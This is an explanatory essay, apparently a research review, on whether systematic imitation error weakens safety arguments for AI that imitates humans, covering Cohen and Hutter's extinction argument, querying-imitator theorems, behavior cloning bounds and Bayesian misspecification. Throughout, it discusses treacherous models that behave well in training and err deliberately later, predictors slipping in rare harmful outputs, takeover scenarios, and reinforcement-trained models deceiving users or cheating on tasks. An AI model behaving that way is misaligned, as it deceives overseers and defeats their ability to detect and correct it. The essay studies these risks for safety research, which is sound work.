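# Does systematic imitation error undermine safety arguments for AI that imitates humans?

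## The safety argument from imitation and its premise about error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from records of someone else doing it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, scores the system's own attempts with a reward and adjusts the system to increase that reward. Imitation learning needs no reward. To build a self-driving car, for example, engineers can record a person driving for a few thousand hours, then train a program to predict what the person did with the wheel and pedals, given what the person saw. The program then drives by doing whatever it predicts the person would have done.

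Safety researchers care about imitation because a system that imitates a harmless person well enough should be about as harmless as that person. By contrast, a capable system that maximizes a reward may do harm if the reward leaves out something important. No imitation is perfect, and the safety argument usually assumes that the remaining error is small and random. Whether the argument still holds when the error is systematic is an open question.

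### The basic terms

In the driving example, the person is the demonstrator and the program is the imitator. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the driver brakes nine times in ten when thirty metres from an amber light, and otherwise drives on, the driver's policy in that situation is 0.9 for braking and 0.1 for driving on. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in a task. A program that picks an action ten times a second has a horizon of 6,000 on a ten-minute trip.

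Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from such records. The learner searches for the policy that gives the highest probability to the actions the demonstrator took. The standard form applies a logarithmic penalty at each recorded step, which is about 0.1 if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gave that action a probability of 0.1. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the same scheme underlies language modeling. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote, so the writers are the demonstrators, each token is an action, and the length of the text is the horizon.

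The model class is the set of policies the learner can represent. Realizability is the assumption that this set contains the demonstrator's true policy, and misspecification is the failure of that assumption. Suppose the driving program chooses its action from the latest camera frame alone, while the driver has a memory. A child runs behind a parked van, and the driver slows down because he remembers the child. A second later the frame shows only the van, and a policy that depends on the frame alone cannot treat this van differently from any other, so the driver's policy is outside the model class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, list as one source of misspecification a demonstrator who uses the full history when the learner cannot. Another source is the limited capacity of a model that has to represent something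 as complicated as all the text on the internet.

Suppose a child is hidden behind one van in a hundred, and the driver slows only for those vans. With unlimited recordings, behavior cloning learns to slow at one van in a hundred, picked at random. The program then matches the driver at about 98 vans out of 100, but it fails to slow for 99 out of 100 hidden children. The imitation error that remains, however much data the learner receives, is called the error floor.

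Two measures of the distance between policies are common in this subject. The KL divergence from P to Q is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It measures, in units called nats, how badly Q predicts samples from P. If a driver never runs a red light and an imitator runs one in a hundred, the divergence from driver to imitator is about 0.01 nats. The divergence from imitator to driver is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something to which the driver's policy gives zero probability. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum, over all outcomes x, of (√P(x) − √Q(x))². It is the same in both orders, never exceeds 2, and is about 0.01 for these two drivers.

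### Cohen and Hutter's argument

The most direct case for the safety of imitators comes from the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the claim that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
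2. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
3. An advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well.

So an advanced imitator will very likely not take control of humanity and let it die out. This conclusion covers only extinction. It would still hold if an imitator ran over a child or ruined a year of someone's research.

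Cohen and Hutter think the argument shifts the burden of proof. They argue that when engineers direct a powerful optimization process at being indistinguishable from humans, they are aiming it at something safe, so anyone who predicts catastrophe should have to defend every step in how it would happen. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They regard those agents as a real extinction risk, and they advise regulators not to delay controlling them by adding burdensome rules for imitators to the same regulations.

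Most of the paper answers six objections. Four of them concern something inside the imitator, or inside the hypotheses it entertains, that has ends of its own and takes over the output:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that a good predictor needs an inner part that decides what to think about, and that this part would see control of the world as a help to prediction. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to form the complicated belief that its choices affect anything outside the computation it is in.
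- Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could plan a takeover. The reply is that a planner only outputs a plan, and the objection gives no reason to think that any other part of the imitator would carry it out.
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the possibility that a predictor would take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings are generating its data and will slip in well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data without the beings.
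- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a hidden agent that behaves well in training to protect itself and acts on its own goals afterwards. Applied to an imitator, Cohen and Hutter say, the story runs into the training process. The hidden agent's one useful job is to let the human imitation through, a constant could do that as well, and training should wear the agent away. They admit that this is not a knockdown argument.

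The essayist Gwern Branwen raises a fifth objection, that the imitator could continue a story about a superintelligence and act out the ending. The reply is that the human author it imitates could not write a plan that works in the real world.

Only the sixth comes close to ordinary structured error, and it is the most interesting one here. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". A learner might pick up the simpler concept in situations where the two look alike, then apply it in similar contexts later. The error would be a wrong generalization that recurs in one kind of situation, with no hijacker involved. Cohen and Hutter give two main answers. First, even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from planning that would seize the world to guarantee a result, so the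 data would count heavily against the wrong concept. Second, a predictor has to fit all of its data, and if a small edit would give a better explanation, an advanced algorithm will likely make it.

The second answer implicitly assumes realizability, because the edit is available only if the model class contains the better explanation. For the driving program that sees one frame at a time, no such edit exists. The first answer is more robust, since a learner that can't represent a human exactly might still easily tell a human from a world-conqueror. But it protects only against errors that large.

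### An average and a particular event

"Imitates well" describes an average. Behavior cloning adds up penalties over the situations that the demonstrator happened to meet, so the total can be good even if the AI behaves terribly in a situation that makes up a small part of it. Safety claims such as "does not take over the world" and "does not hit the child" are about particular events. Inferring them from good average imitation requires a further premise about how the error is distributed across situations.

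Cohen and Hutter could fairly respond that a takeover, unlike a single driving error, would take a long series of acts that are all foreign to the human, and that a small error rate makes such a series extremely unlikely. This reply is strong, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose a takeover requires fifty such acts and the imitator commits each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, the chance of all fifty is 1 in 10 to the power of 100. If the first act instead puts the imitator in a position where the other forty-nine are nearly certain to follow, the chance is about 1 in 100, even though the error rate at the first step is the same.

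Frequency of use also matters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, in part because of repeated exposure. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million has about a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a million conversations. For most failures this does not matter much, but it matters a great deal if one occurrence is enough to cause severe harm.

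No human has gained total control over humanity, but no human has been in a position to do so easily either, which raises a separate worry about the first premise. The historical record contains almost no data on what people would do with such an opportunity, so an imitator that had one would be extrapolating. One reply is that an imitator of an ordinary person will have ordinary powers and never face the choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes this. It argues that imitating humans may not limit a system to human ability, because the system can write and run tools across many machines, search through possibilities faster than any person can, and copy itself, while groups of humans are limited by the slow pace of speech and writing. If so, the imitator may reach situations that its demonstrators never recorded, and a good score on the recordings is weak evidence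 of how it would act in them.

Some formal results bound particular events instead of averages. The best known is in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a guarantee for an imitator that queries the demonstrator when it is unsure.

### How inexact can the imitation be?

Yudkowsky had stated the problem plainly some years earlier. Christiano had proposed building a powerful and trustworthy system out of many imitated people, each working for a short time, and then training new imitators on the combined output. Yudkowsky responded in 2018 with a long critique, *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies inserted.

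Yudkowsky writes that an exact imitation of a human has exactly the human's alignment properties, and that this avoids the usual ways in which he expects reinforcement learning to go wrong. He asks how fast these guarantees disappear as the imitation becomes less exact, and what measure of distance makes an imperfect imitation "near" the original.

Yudkowsky considers several ways an imitator could be similar to the human it imitates. If we knew for certain that the imitator "behaves exactly like Paul Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber", with no other differences, he thinks we would have a pretty good guarantee that it was not pursuing anything Christiano would not pursue. It would make more mistakes than Christiano, but they would be the mistakes of a well-meaning person. If we knew only that the imitator passes a Turing test, meaning that a human judge cannot tell it from a human, Yudkowsky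 thinks we would lose that guarantee. The test rules out only what the judge can notice, and an output can have hidden side effects that pass inspection. He is nearly as pessimistic about relying on geometric closeness between the outputs, which he expects a clever adversary to exploit quickly.

Both imitators are "close" to the human in some everyday sense. They differ in the kind of error they make, which can't be determined from a single number for the amount of error.

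Cohen and Hutter's "indistinguishability from humans" falls between the two cases. Behavior cloning is a stricter test than a human judge because its logarithmic penalty applies to any difference that shows up in the data, noticed or not, but the penalty can be tiny. Yudkowsky gives an example of a network of imitated people who exchange a quadrillion messages. For each of a billion of those messages, a malicious predictor gives a harmful substitute a one-in-a-million chance, so a full run would contain about a thousand harmful messages. To catch the predictor, someone compares its forecasts with what a real person writes. Each comparison uses a day of a person's thinking and yields about a millionth of a nat of evidence, so a million comparisons shift the odds against the predictor by a factor of only 2.7. Christiano disagreed about how much data this would take. His best guess was that,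 under plausible assumptions, a cleverer scheme would need only a fixed number of samples per bad predictor, though he called the problem tricky. An honest predictor with a rare and harmful bias would be just as hard to detect from its average score as Yudkowsky's malicious one.

The order of the KL divergence matters here too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, observe that training an imitator reliably shrinks the divergence only in the direction from demonstrator to imitator. In that direction, the driver who never runs a red light and the imitator who sometimes does are 0.01 nats apart. Training does not guarantee a small divergence in the reverse direction, which is infinite in this example because the imitator sometimes does something the driver never does. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues show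 that a third policy and the demonstrator can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the third policy is infinitely far from the demonstrator. They do not conclude that a different distance would solve the problem. In their analysis, total variation distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one policy into another, is a worse safety constraint than KL divergence, even when the imitation is perfect.

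Christiano's main reply to Yudkowsky was that he did not rely on perfect imitation. He agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden side effects, but said he did not find it plausible. He relied instead on two other defenses. The first, which he calls informed oversight, is a smarter overseer that can see some of the weaker system's reasoning and tell when an action has an undesirable side effect. The second is a set of techniques for worst-case performance, which look for situations where the system is especially likely to do harm, or for proof that it will not. He wrote that his imitators would "mess up all over the place" and that the aim was to arrange things so that being much dumber does not break alignment.

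In effect, Christiano is betting on errors of the five-IQ-points kind and developing oversight and reliability methods to catch the rest. His position is coherent, but he gives up the simple version of the safety argument, in which good imitation is enough for safety. He said that if someone convinced him that either oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

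The two men also agreed on why exact imitation is unachievable. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone precisely is harder than outperforming them. A program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one that plays so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference. Similarly, a person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. He wrote that to imitate a human perfectly, a learner would need a hypothesis space that included systems equivalent to entire human brains. This restates the realizability assumption, and he thought that any learner that satisfied it would already be a superintelligence, with all the dangers the scheme was meant to avoid.

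### Why today's leading models are indirect evidence

The chatbots and agents in wide use today can't settle this question, because they are not pure imitators. Cohen and colleagues describe all the cutting-edge language models of their time as reinforcement learning agents built on a purely predictive base. Developers first train the base model by next-token prediction on human text, which is behavior cloning. They then train it further to earn a reward, with a KL penalty for straying far from the base model.

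This second stage makes the model's behavior harder to interpret as evidence about imitation. When such a model deceives a user or cheats on a task, the cause may be the reward rather than a flaw in the imitation, so Cohen and Hutter, who already think that reinforcement learning agents are dangerous, need not count it against their argument. When the model behaves well, the further training may be the reason. Its behavior is still some evidence, because the later training starts from the imitator and can amplify its errors.

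A base model before the second stage is a better test case, but its demonstrators are people who posted text on the internet, and nobody vetted them for safety. The cleanest experiments are small, such as those in which Foster and colleagues trained imitators by behavior cloning alone on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They could vary the horizon and directly measure how far the imitator fell short of the demonstrator. The demonstrator was itself a program trained by reinforcement learning, which made the shortfall easy to measure but meant that the experiments didn't test imitation of humans.

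## What the guarantees prove when the human can be represented exactly

A proof that an imitator is safe has to connect something the learner controls, such as its fit to the demonstrator's actions, with the probability of a particular event, such as hitting a child. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues do this for an imitator that keeps learning while it acts and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee for ordinary behavior cloning from a fixed set of recordings. Both results assume realizability, which means that the demonstrator's policy is one of the policies the learner can represent.

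### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Most theory about imitation assumes that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Their own setting has no restarts, even during training, so such a program would have only one car. The environment and the demonstrator can both be random and can depend on everything that has happened so far. However, the imitator can query the demonstrator at any step, and the demonstrator then picks the action.

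The imitator starts with a list of demonstrator models, each of which is a policy the demonstrator might have. Each model has a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. The list can be infinite. One of the paper's examples contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the demonstrator's past choices, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's own choices don't count, since they carry no information about the demonstrator.
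2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. It queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability, written θ.

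Suppose α is 0.01 and four models of a driver have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. The last model is not in the top set because its weight of 0.001 is less than 0.01 times the total weight of 1. At an amber light, the other three assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 to braking, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 to driving on. The program therefore brakes with probability 0.8, drives on with probability 0.05, and asks the driver with probability 0.15.

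If the three models agreed exactly, the program would never ask. If one were certain the driver would swerve and the other two were certain he would not, every minimum would be zero and the program would always ask. So as long as the true model is in the top set, a wrong model can at most cause extra queries, and cannot make the program do something the driver would never do.

### How often it asks

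Let w be the prior weight on the model that matches the demonstrator exactly, and let |A| be the number of available actions. Theorem 1 limits the querying:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over all steps, and E denotes the expected value. Since the total is finite, the query probability θ must shrink toward zero, but it can do so slowly. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the cubes would sum to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would keep asking indefinitely. θ is cubed because the imitator learns only when it asks. The proof first limits the squared disagreement between the top models at steps where the demonstrator acts, and those steps occur with probability θ, which adds the third factor.

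Theorem 2 guarantees that the true model stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. A gambler who starts with $1,000, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching $100,000. The proof applies the same kind of bound to the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which never rises on average as evidence comes in. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, the reciprocal starts at 1,000, and the true model is sure to be in the top set while the reciprocal is below 100,000. The true model therefore stays in the set with at least 99 percent probability.

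Theorem 3 shows that, if this happens, the imitator converges to the demonstrator. The gap between them at each step is the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the probability that the imitator itself picks the action and the demonstrator's probability for it. The expected sum of the cubed gaps over all steps is at most the bound on querying divided by 1 − α/w.

But the bound on querying is enormous. With the same w and α, it is about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ times the number of actions. Because θ is never more than 1, the theorem allows a query at every step until the number of steps reaches the bound. A driving program that chose between two actions ten times a second would take about 150 billion years to reach it. Reducing the failure probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent requires an α ten times smaller, which makes the bound a thousand times larger. Since α must be below w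 for the guarantee to be informative, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation nearly doubles the weight on the true model. The initial period helps much less if most of the wrong models behave like the demonstrator during it.

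The toy experiment did far better than the bound. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some wrong set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

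With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the demonstrator made only about 4 percent of the recommendations. If the prior weights are equal, the theorem's bound for this case is above 10⁵⁰. The gap suggests that the algorithm can be much more practical than the proof implies. But this is an easy case. Every recommendation for a client provides evidence about all four of that client's features, so no wrong model can match the demonstrator for thousands of recommendations and then make one terrible mistake.

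### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The last two theorems compare entire histories. They require the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", meaning that they respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over the first t steps, given that the true model stays in the top set:

KL ≤ C · t^(2/3) − ln(1 − α/w)

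where C = α⁻¹ · |A|^(1/3) · (24/w + 12)^(1/3) / (1 − α/w)²

The bound applies to the direction of divergence that behavior cloning does not keep small. Because the bound is finite, the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do. The total divergence can keep growing, but more slowly than the length of the run. If the run becomes a thousand times longer, the main term of the bound becomes a hundred times larger, so its average per step falls to a tenth of what it was.

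Theorem 5, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness", is the main result for safety. It starts from a bound on a single step. The imitator picks any given action itself with at most the demonstrator's probability, because it uses the minimum probability over a set of models that includes the true one. With probability θ, it instead asks the demonstrator, who picks that action with the usual probability. So the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the demonstrator were acting.

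In the amber light example, suppose the first model is true, so the driver brakes with probability 0.9. The program brakes with probability 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.935, which is below the limit of 1.15 × 0.9. Over many steps, these limits multiply. If the demonstrator would never cause some event, the imitator's probability of causing it is also zero, as long as the true model stays in the top set.

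For an event that is unlikely but possible, let p be the probability that it would occur within t steps if the demonstrator acted the whole time. Theorem 5 bounds the probability that the event occurs under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set:

P ≤ t²S / [ln(t²S/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S/p)^(1/3)/3)]³

Here S is Theorem 1's limit on querying. The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With w at 0.001, α at 0.00001, two actions and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about 1 in 10 to the power of 158 million. Each factor (1 + θ) is at most 2, which gives a better bound here of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times p, but this is still useless for any realistic p. The bounds are weak because Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and a rare bad event might coincide with unusually heavy querying.

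Theorem 5 is still the right kind of guarantee for safety because it ties the imitator's probability of causing an event to the demonstrator's, so nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance or decide how bad each one is. A bound on average loss instead assumes a worst possible loss, say 1, and limits how much worse than the demonstrator the imitator does on average. If the limit is 0.01, an imitator can satisfy it while causing the worst outcome in one run out of a hundred, even if the demonstrator would cause it in one run out of a billion. Cohen and colleagues argue that people tolerate events with a one-in-ten chance but keep the probability of most truly devastating events below 1 percent. An increase from one in a billion to 1 percent should therefore worry us much more than an increase from 1 percent to 2 percent. If a demonstrator never causes some event, there may be an arbitrarily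 good reason.

But the theorem covers only runs in which the true model stays in the top set. In the example, an imitator could cause a catastrophe in every one of the other 1 percent of runs without contradicting the theorem. To reduce that 1 percent to one in a billion, the designers would need an α of 10⁻¹², which raises the bound on querying to about 2.4 × 10⁴⁰ times the number of actions.

### Learning from recordings alone

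Behavior cloning cannot ask for help after training. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues prove for it is nevertheless much tighter in some respects. The learner receives n recordings of complete runs, called trajectories. Adding up the logarithmic penalties over a trajectory measures how improbable the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions was under a policy, so the learner ends up with the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. If the model class is finite, with |Π| policies including the demonstrator's, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

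squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

This is the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole trajectories. The formula does not include the horizon, whereas older bounds on the imitator's performance grew with the square of the horizon. For a demonstrator who never acts randomly, the new analysis counts the trajectories in which the two policies disagree at least once. Until they first disagree, both policies pass through the same situations, so it makes no difference which one is in control.

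The guarantee can still depend on the horizon H in two ways. First, ln |Π| grows in proportion to H if the learner needs a separate policy for each step, though it need not grow if one policy serves for every step. Second, the worst possible total loss grows with H if losses accumulate at every step.

The experiments mostly fit this account. On the simulated walking robot, the imitator's shortfall was largely the same for horizons between 50 and 500 steps. It grew with the horizon when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same network architecture as its demonstrator to make sure that realizability held, so their results give no evidence about how often it holds.

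By a lemma in the same paper, the imitator's probability of causing an event is at most twice the demonstrator's, plus the squared Hellinger distance. With a model class as large as the travel agency's, 1,000 trajectories and a δ of 1 percent, the squared distance is at most 0.036, so an event that the demonstrator never causes could still happen in up to 3.6 percent of the imitator's runs. Lowering this bound below one in a billion would take about 36 billion trajectories.

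If the prior weights are equal, w is 1/|Π|. The amount of data behavior cloning needs then grows with the logarithm of 1/w, while the bound for the querying imitator grows at least with the fourth power of 1/w. But as long as the true model stays in its top set, the querying imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Behavior cloning doesn't guarantee this for events too rare to affect its fit to the data.

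### Christiano's objection

Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2021), announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Christiano soon questioned the number of queries it required. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a learner will select a model with its own goals, which predicts well until it has a chance to do harm. Participants in the discussion called such models treacherous.

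Christiano imagined N hypotheses about a human, only one of which is correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. If N is 1,000, then at one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, the correct hypothesis and 998 of the wrong ones predict the right action, and a different wrong hypothesis predicts something else each time. The split is therefore always 999 to one. Following the majority would be right 999 times and catastrophic once, so the imitator can be safe only by asking the human all 1,000 times. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, and for a model as complicated as a person, w might be unimaginably small.

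Cohen accepted the conclusion, though he noted that the queries would rule out some wrong hypotheses along the way, and he added that "the bound I prove is worse". He argued that the example is unrealistic. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. While observations keep eliminating rivals at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If they stop doing so, the surviving rivals are treacherous models, which can predict the human well but err on purpose. The number of further queries then depends at most linearly on the ratio of the weight on treacherous models to the weight on the correct one, which Cohen thought was acceptable.

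Christiano was not convinced, writing that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the correct model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, the treacherous model would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the correct one, which corresponds to about 10³⁰ queries. Cohen's best guess was that the correct model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also compute when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a long description of a human and then run it.

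Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher in the discussion, sketched an algorithm for the case where the human never acts randomly. It assumes that treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and that the true model has a weight of at least δ (here a weight, not the failure probability in Foster and colleagues' bound). The algorithm acts without asking the human when one answer's weight exceeds the other's by more than ε, or when no surviving hypothesis supports the other answer. It makes roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic humans, but the size of ε/δ remained unresolved, and he gave significant probability to its being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

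Christiano's argument doesn't require malice. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar worst case, in which many models nearly match the demonstrator but each goes wrong at a different step. Ordinary models of a driver could do this if each were wrong about a different rare kind of accident. Cohen's point about early learning is persuasive for hypotheses that get everyday behavior wrong, because everyday data soon eliminates them. It is much less persuasive for hypotheses that are wrong only in rare situations, and those hypotheses matter most for safety.

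The algorithm is also hard to apply in practice because it compares many models, while training a neural network usually produces one. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger responded that networks trained by the same process tend to behave in highly correlated ways. If so, they might agree on a mistake, and the imitator would not query the human.

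### A positive weight on the true human

All of these bounds require the model class to include the true human. For the querying imitator, this means w must be greater than zero. As w approaches zero, the term 24/w grows without limit, and once w falls to α, the guarantee that the true model stays in the top set becomes vacuous. If the true model starts with zero weight, more data cannot raise that weight, because the algorithm updates weights by multiplication. For behavior cloning, the bound on the Hellinger distance holds only if one of the |Π| policies is the demonstrator's.

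Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout their paper, but they acknowledge that it is infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. Their querying rule doesn't detect this problem, since it responds to disagreement between models, and models that all leave out the same fact about the human can still agree.

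## What remains when the human lies outside the model class

A human demonstrator is almost certain to lie outside any model class that engineers can build, because models have limited capacity and people act on information that the learner never receives. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury et al., 2025) gives the example of hand gestures at an intersection, which a human driver understands and a self-driving car may not recognize. Differences between human and robot bodies cause similar problems. A robot arm may copy a person well enough to bring a peg close to a hole, then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

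Larger models reduce the capacity problem but don't supply missing information. If someone writes "I can't make it on Thursday" because of a phone call that the email thread never mentions, even the best possible imitator working only from the thread can only decline meetings at random, at the person's overall rate.

### What more data and computing can fix

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide a learner's shortfall into finite sample error, optimization error and misspecification error. To see the difference, suppose a person says yes to 60 percent of requests of a certain kind, and the imitator has to learn that number.

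If the model class contains every percentage, an estimate from 100 recorded answers is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 answers by about half a point. This is finite sample error, and more data removes it. If the data clearly favor 60 percent but the training procedure stops its search at 55, the gap is optimization error, which a better search removes. If the class contains only two policies, which say yes with probability 1/3 and 2/3, the closer one is 6.7 percentage points away from 60 percent. This gap is misspecification error, and no amount of data or computing will reduce it.

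The error floor can be higher than the misspecification error, which is the error of the best policy in the class, because a training method may produce a worse policy even with unlimited data.

### Where Bayesian learning settles

The posterior of a Bayesian learner, such as the querying imitator, is the set of weights it gives its models after seeing data. If the class contains the truth, the posterior normally concentrates on the truth. For classes that don't contain it, Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a limited set of models, which may have more than one member. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved for a broad range of such cases that the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest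 KL divergence from the truth.

For the person who says yes 60 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per answer to the 2/3 model and about 0.15 nats to the 1/3 model, so the posterior settles on 2/3. If the person said yes exactly half the time, the two models would be equally close. Each yes doubles the odds for 2/3 and each no halves them, so the odds would wander forever between near certainty in one model and near certainty in the other. Berk gives an example of this failure to converge.

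Even when there is a single nearest model, the posterior does not always converge to it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that convergence requires assumptions beyond the usual one, which is roughly that the prior gives some weight to the models around the nearest one.

Bayesian inference can fail even on an ordinary statistical task when every model is wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; revised journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen fitted curves to simulated data. A fair coin determined whether each point was placed at exactly (0, 0) or given a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus random noise. The models were all wrong because they assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best of them was a flat line at zero, which was also the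 simplest and had substantial prior weight. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted the heights badly.

The easy points at (0, 0) caused the problem, which disappeared when Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise the same everywhere in the data. Their remedy, SafeBayes, makes the learner respond less strongly to each observation. In one version of the experiment, it gave each observation about 0.4 of the standard weight, and the predictions became good again.

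Their explanation is that a weighted average of models can predict better than any of its members. In the yes-or-no case, an average with weight 0.8 on the 2/3 model and 0.2 on the 1/3 model gives yes a probability of exactly 60 percent, which neither model does alone. In the curve-fitting experiment, the average got a better logarithmic score than the best single model, even though its typical curve was far from the truth. Behavior cloning uses the same logarithmic score, so a good score does not guarantee good behavior by other standards. But the experiment did not test imitation, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether similar failures occur in real-world data needs further study.

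### An imitator that stops asking while it is wrong

The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues asks the human for help when its leading models disagree. Suppose its model class contains only the 1/3 and 2/3 models, with equal prior weights, and α is 10⁻¹⁴, as in the travel agency experiment. The human says yes 60 percent of the time.

At first, both models are in the top set. The lowest probability that either gives is 1/3 for a yes and 1/3 for a no, so the imitator asks the human at one step in three. The 1/3 model drops out once the human's yeses outnumber the noes by 47, because 2⁴⁷ is the first power of two above 10¹⁴. The lead grows by 0.2 per demonstration on average, so this takes about 235 demonstrations, or roughly 700 steps.

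After that, only the 2/3 model is left. No other model can give a different prediction, so the imitator never queries the human again. It says yes 66.7 percent of the time, 6.7 percentage points too often. The error is permanent because the weights change only when the human acts, and the human no longer does.

Before the evidence eliminated the 1/3 model, the imitator's caution worked even though both models were wrong. The true value of 60 percent lies between their estimates, so taking the lower estimate for each action gave both actions a lower probability than the human does, as the safety guarantee requires. This protection depended on having a model on each side of the true value, so it was lost with the 1/3 model.

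So disagreement among the models indicates error only while they err in different ways. This is an inference from the algorithm's rules, which Cohen and colleagues neither state nor prove. They leave even approximate realizability outside the scope of their paper.

The driving program sees one camera frame at a time, so it cannot tell which vans hide a child. As recordings accumulate, its leading models converge on slowing at 1 percent of vans, and their disagreement shrinks toward zero. The program therefore almost never asks the driver for help at a van, even though only he knows about the child.

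Another way of handing over control may fail more gradually. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that can stop itself when conditions differ from those in training, and finds that the method "degrades gracefully" when the demonstrator is outside the class. The analysis covers demonstrators and policies that never act randomly. It measures misspecification by the probability that a policy departs from the demonstrator at least once during a run, using the higher of the probabilities in training and deployment. For a policy that never slows at vans, that probability is about 63 percent on a trip past 100 vans, which is so large that graceful degradation offers little reassurance.

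### Is the imitator as safe as the best model in its class?

To extend their guarantee, Cohen and colleagues conjecture that if the model class's best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either.

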